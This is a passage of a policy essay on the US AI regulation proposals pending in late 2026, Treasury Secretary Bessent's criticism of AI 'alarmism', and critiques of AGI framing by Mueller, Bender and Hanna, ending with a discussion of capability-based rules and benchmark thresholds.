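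By early December, three broader proposals were before Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone other than the developer evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revised FRONTIER Act, now led by the Democrat Lori Trahan, as the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

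The SAFE AI Act is also the first of these bills to address the pace of AI development. It would let regulators limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or how much the company puts into developing them, and require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The provision responds to the prospect of AI building its own successors, as did "Pacing the Frontier", the July statement by AI companies' staff.

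| Proposal or statement | Date in 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's plan | July | Hacking and biological weapons, with AGI a few years away |
| Altman's and Amodei's plans | Summer | Hacking and biological weapons |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | OpenAI's July incident |
| FRONTIER Act, first version | 23 July | Rapid progress and catastrophic risk |
| Schiff's post, before his MONITOR Act | 13 September | Rogue agents and experts' warnings, with AGI ahead |
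| Sanders's bill | 23 September | Superintelligence |
| SAFE AI Act | December | Fast-growing capabilities and automated research, judging by its provisions |

Politicians do not always give their real reasons. A senator whose attention was first caught by a headline about AGI has good reason to cite a hacking incident in public instead, because colleagues can dispute the headline more easily. But the July proposals came before the September declarations, and the later proposals mostly develop concerns that had already been raised.

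The SAFE AI Act shows how legislation can fail to reflect urgency about AI. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the act's provisions would take 18 months to take effect. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those provisions would start in September 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this a very long wait given the pace of progress. It would be too long for someone who thinks superintelligence is a year away.

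### Bessent and "alarmism without solutions"

In September, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for the industry to slow work on its most advanced models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that the United States could not pause, and on 3 October he criticized the people issuing the warnings. "This alarmism without solutions by some of the AI community, that's not leadership," he told Axios, as quoted in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026). When the interviewer raised executives' calls for regulation, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down." Bessent thought that the companies should take responsibility for the risks.

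Bessent's complaint is fair to people who predict disaster without proposing what to do about it, but not to Hassabis, Altman and Amodei, who had all published detailed plans by the middle of July. His advice to slow down also ignores their reason for wanting the government involved, which is that a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival. Bessent applied the same reasoning to China. "We cannot lose our lead to the Chinese," he said, adding that Chinese models could be 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones but lacked guardrails. If competition prevents a country from slowing down alone, it probably does the same to a company.

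Bessent opposed the slowdown that others thought AI's dangers justified, but he took some of those dangers seriously enough to negotiate over them. Stan reports that Bessent had discussed rogue agents and terrorists' use of AI with China's vice premier, and that the United States planned to propose a system for warning China about serious incidents. President Trump, by contrast, had called warnings of AI doom a hoax.

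None of Bessent's quoted remarks mentions AGI, but The Next Web filed the story in its AGI section. That choice may affect how urgent the story seems, even though the people in it are arguing about China, hacking and who should take responsibility for the risks.

### The criticism that AGI talk distorts policy

Some critics think the word does harm well before it appears in a statute. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts from the governance of digital technology. He thinks the illusion rests on three mistaken assumptions: that a machine can have intelligence that is general in the sense AGI requires, that it will have goals and a drive to survive as living things do, and that superior intelligence would give it almost unlimited power over physical resources and institutions. On this view,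 AGI will not come in the form governments expect, and in preparing for it they may adopt sweeping controls on ordinary computing.

In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat "AI" itself as largely a marketing term for a mixture of unrelated technologies. They argue that those who promise AGI will save the world and those who warn it will destroy the world have a lot in common, because both tell the public that AI companies' products will become extraordinarily powerful. Meanwhile, less attention goes to automated decisions that discriminate, to surveillance, and to the workers whose labour and writing the systems depend on.

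Companies could benefit if policy did not cover current systems. A firm that asks for strict rules on a future model seems responsible today but has no rules to follow until that model exists. Altman came close to this position in October 2025, when he reserved very careful safety testing for "extremely superhuman" models. If legislators had followed that advice, and companies had kept describing each new model as merely AGI, the testing might never have begun.

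The plans of 2026 fit the criticism less well, since they would require outside testing of the companies' next models before release. But they also contain something the companies want. Constantin notes that all three chief executives preferred American leadership to a patchwork of state rules, and a weak federal law could burden them less than several strong state laws. Bullock raised this objection to another federal proposal, the Great American AI Act. He thought it contained the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed by that July, but would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. None of the three bills pending in December would override stronger state laws, so they would not give the companies that advantage, even if the companies had hoped for it.

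The usual reply to Mueller, Bender and Hanna is that rules based on capability need no agreement about AGI. If a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in a hospital's software, a regulator can require safeguards whether or not the model counts as AGI. The three mistakes Mueller identifies are a strong objection to a law justified only by the risk of a machine seizing power, but a much weaker one to requiring incident reports after a cyberattack, since an attack can happen even if the machine has no goals of its own.

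This reply works better against Mueller's argument than against Bender and Hanna's. They could point out that SB 53 does not use the word AGI and still does not cover most of the harms they care about. Suppose employers use a small model to screen job applications and it wrongly rejects 100,000 people because of their race. The model falls far below California's computing threshold. Even if it didn't, the harm would not count as catastrophic, because nobody died and no property was damaged. Lawmakers can address such cases in other laws, and the EU's AI Act has a separate chapter on high-risk uses, including hiring, that applies regardless of computing power. Hoes and Gilardi found that people can worry about both kinds of harm at once, but a legislature has limited time to address them.

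Rules based on capability also cause disputes, because someone has to choose the test. If a law required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, OpenAI and the regulator could both have cited a genuine result, since Astra's two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, fall on either side of that line. Legislators could settle this by naming the harness in advance or by counting the highest score. They would then have to keep revising the test as models improved, and the companies would probably know more about its weaknesses than the regulator. That is a lot of work, but engineers and officials can do it without first agreeing on what intelligence is.
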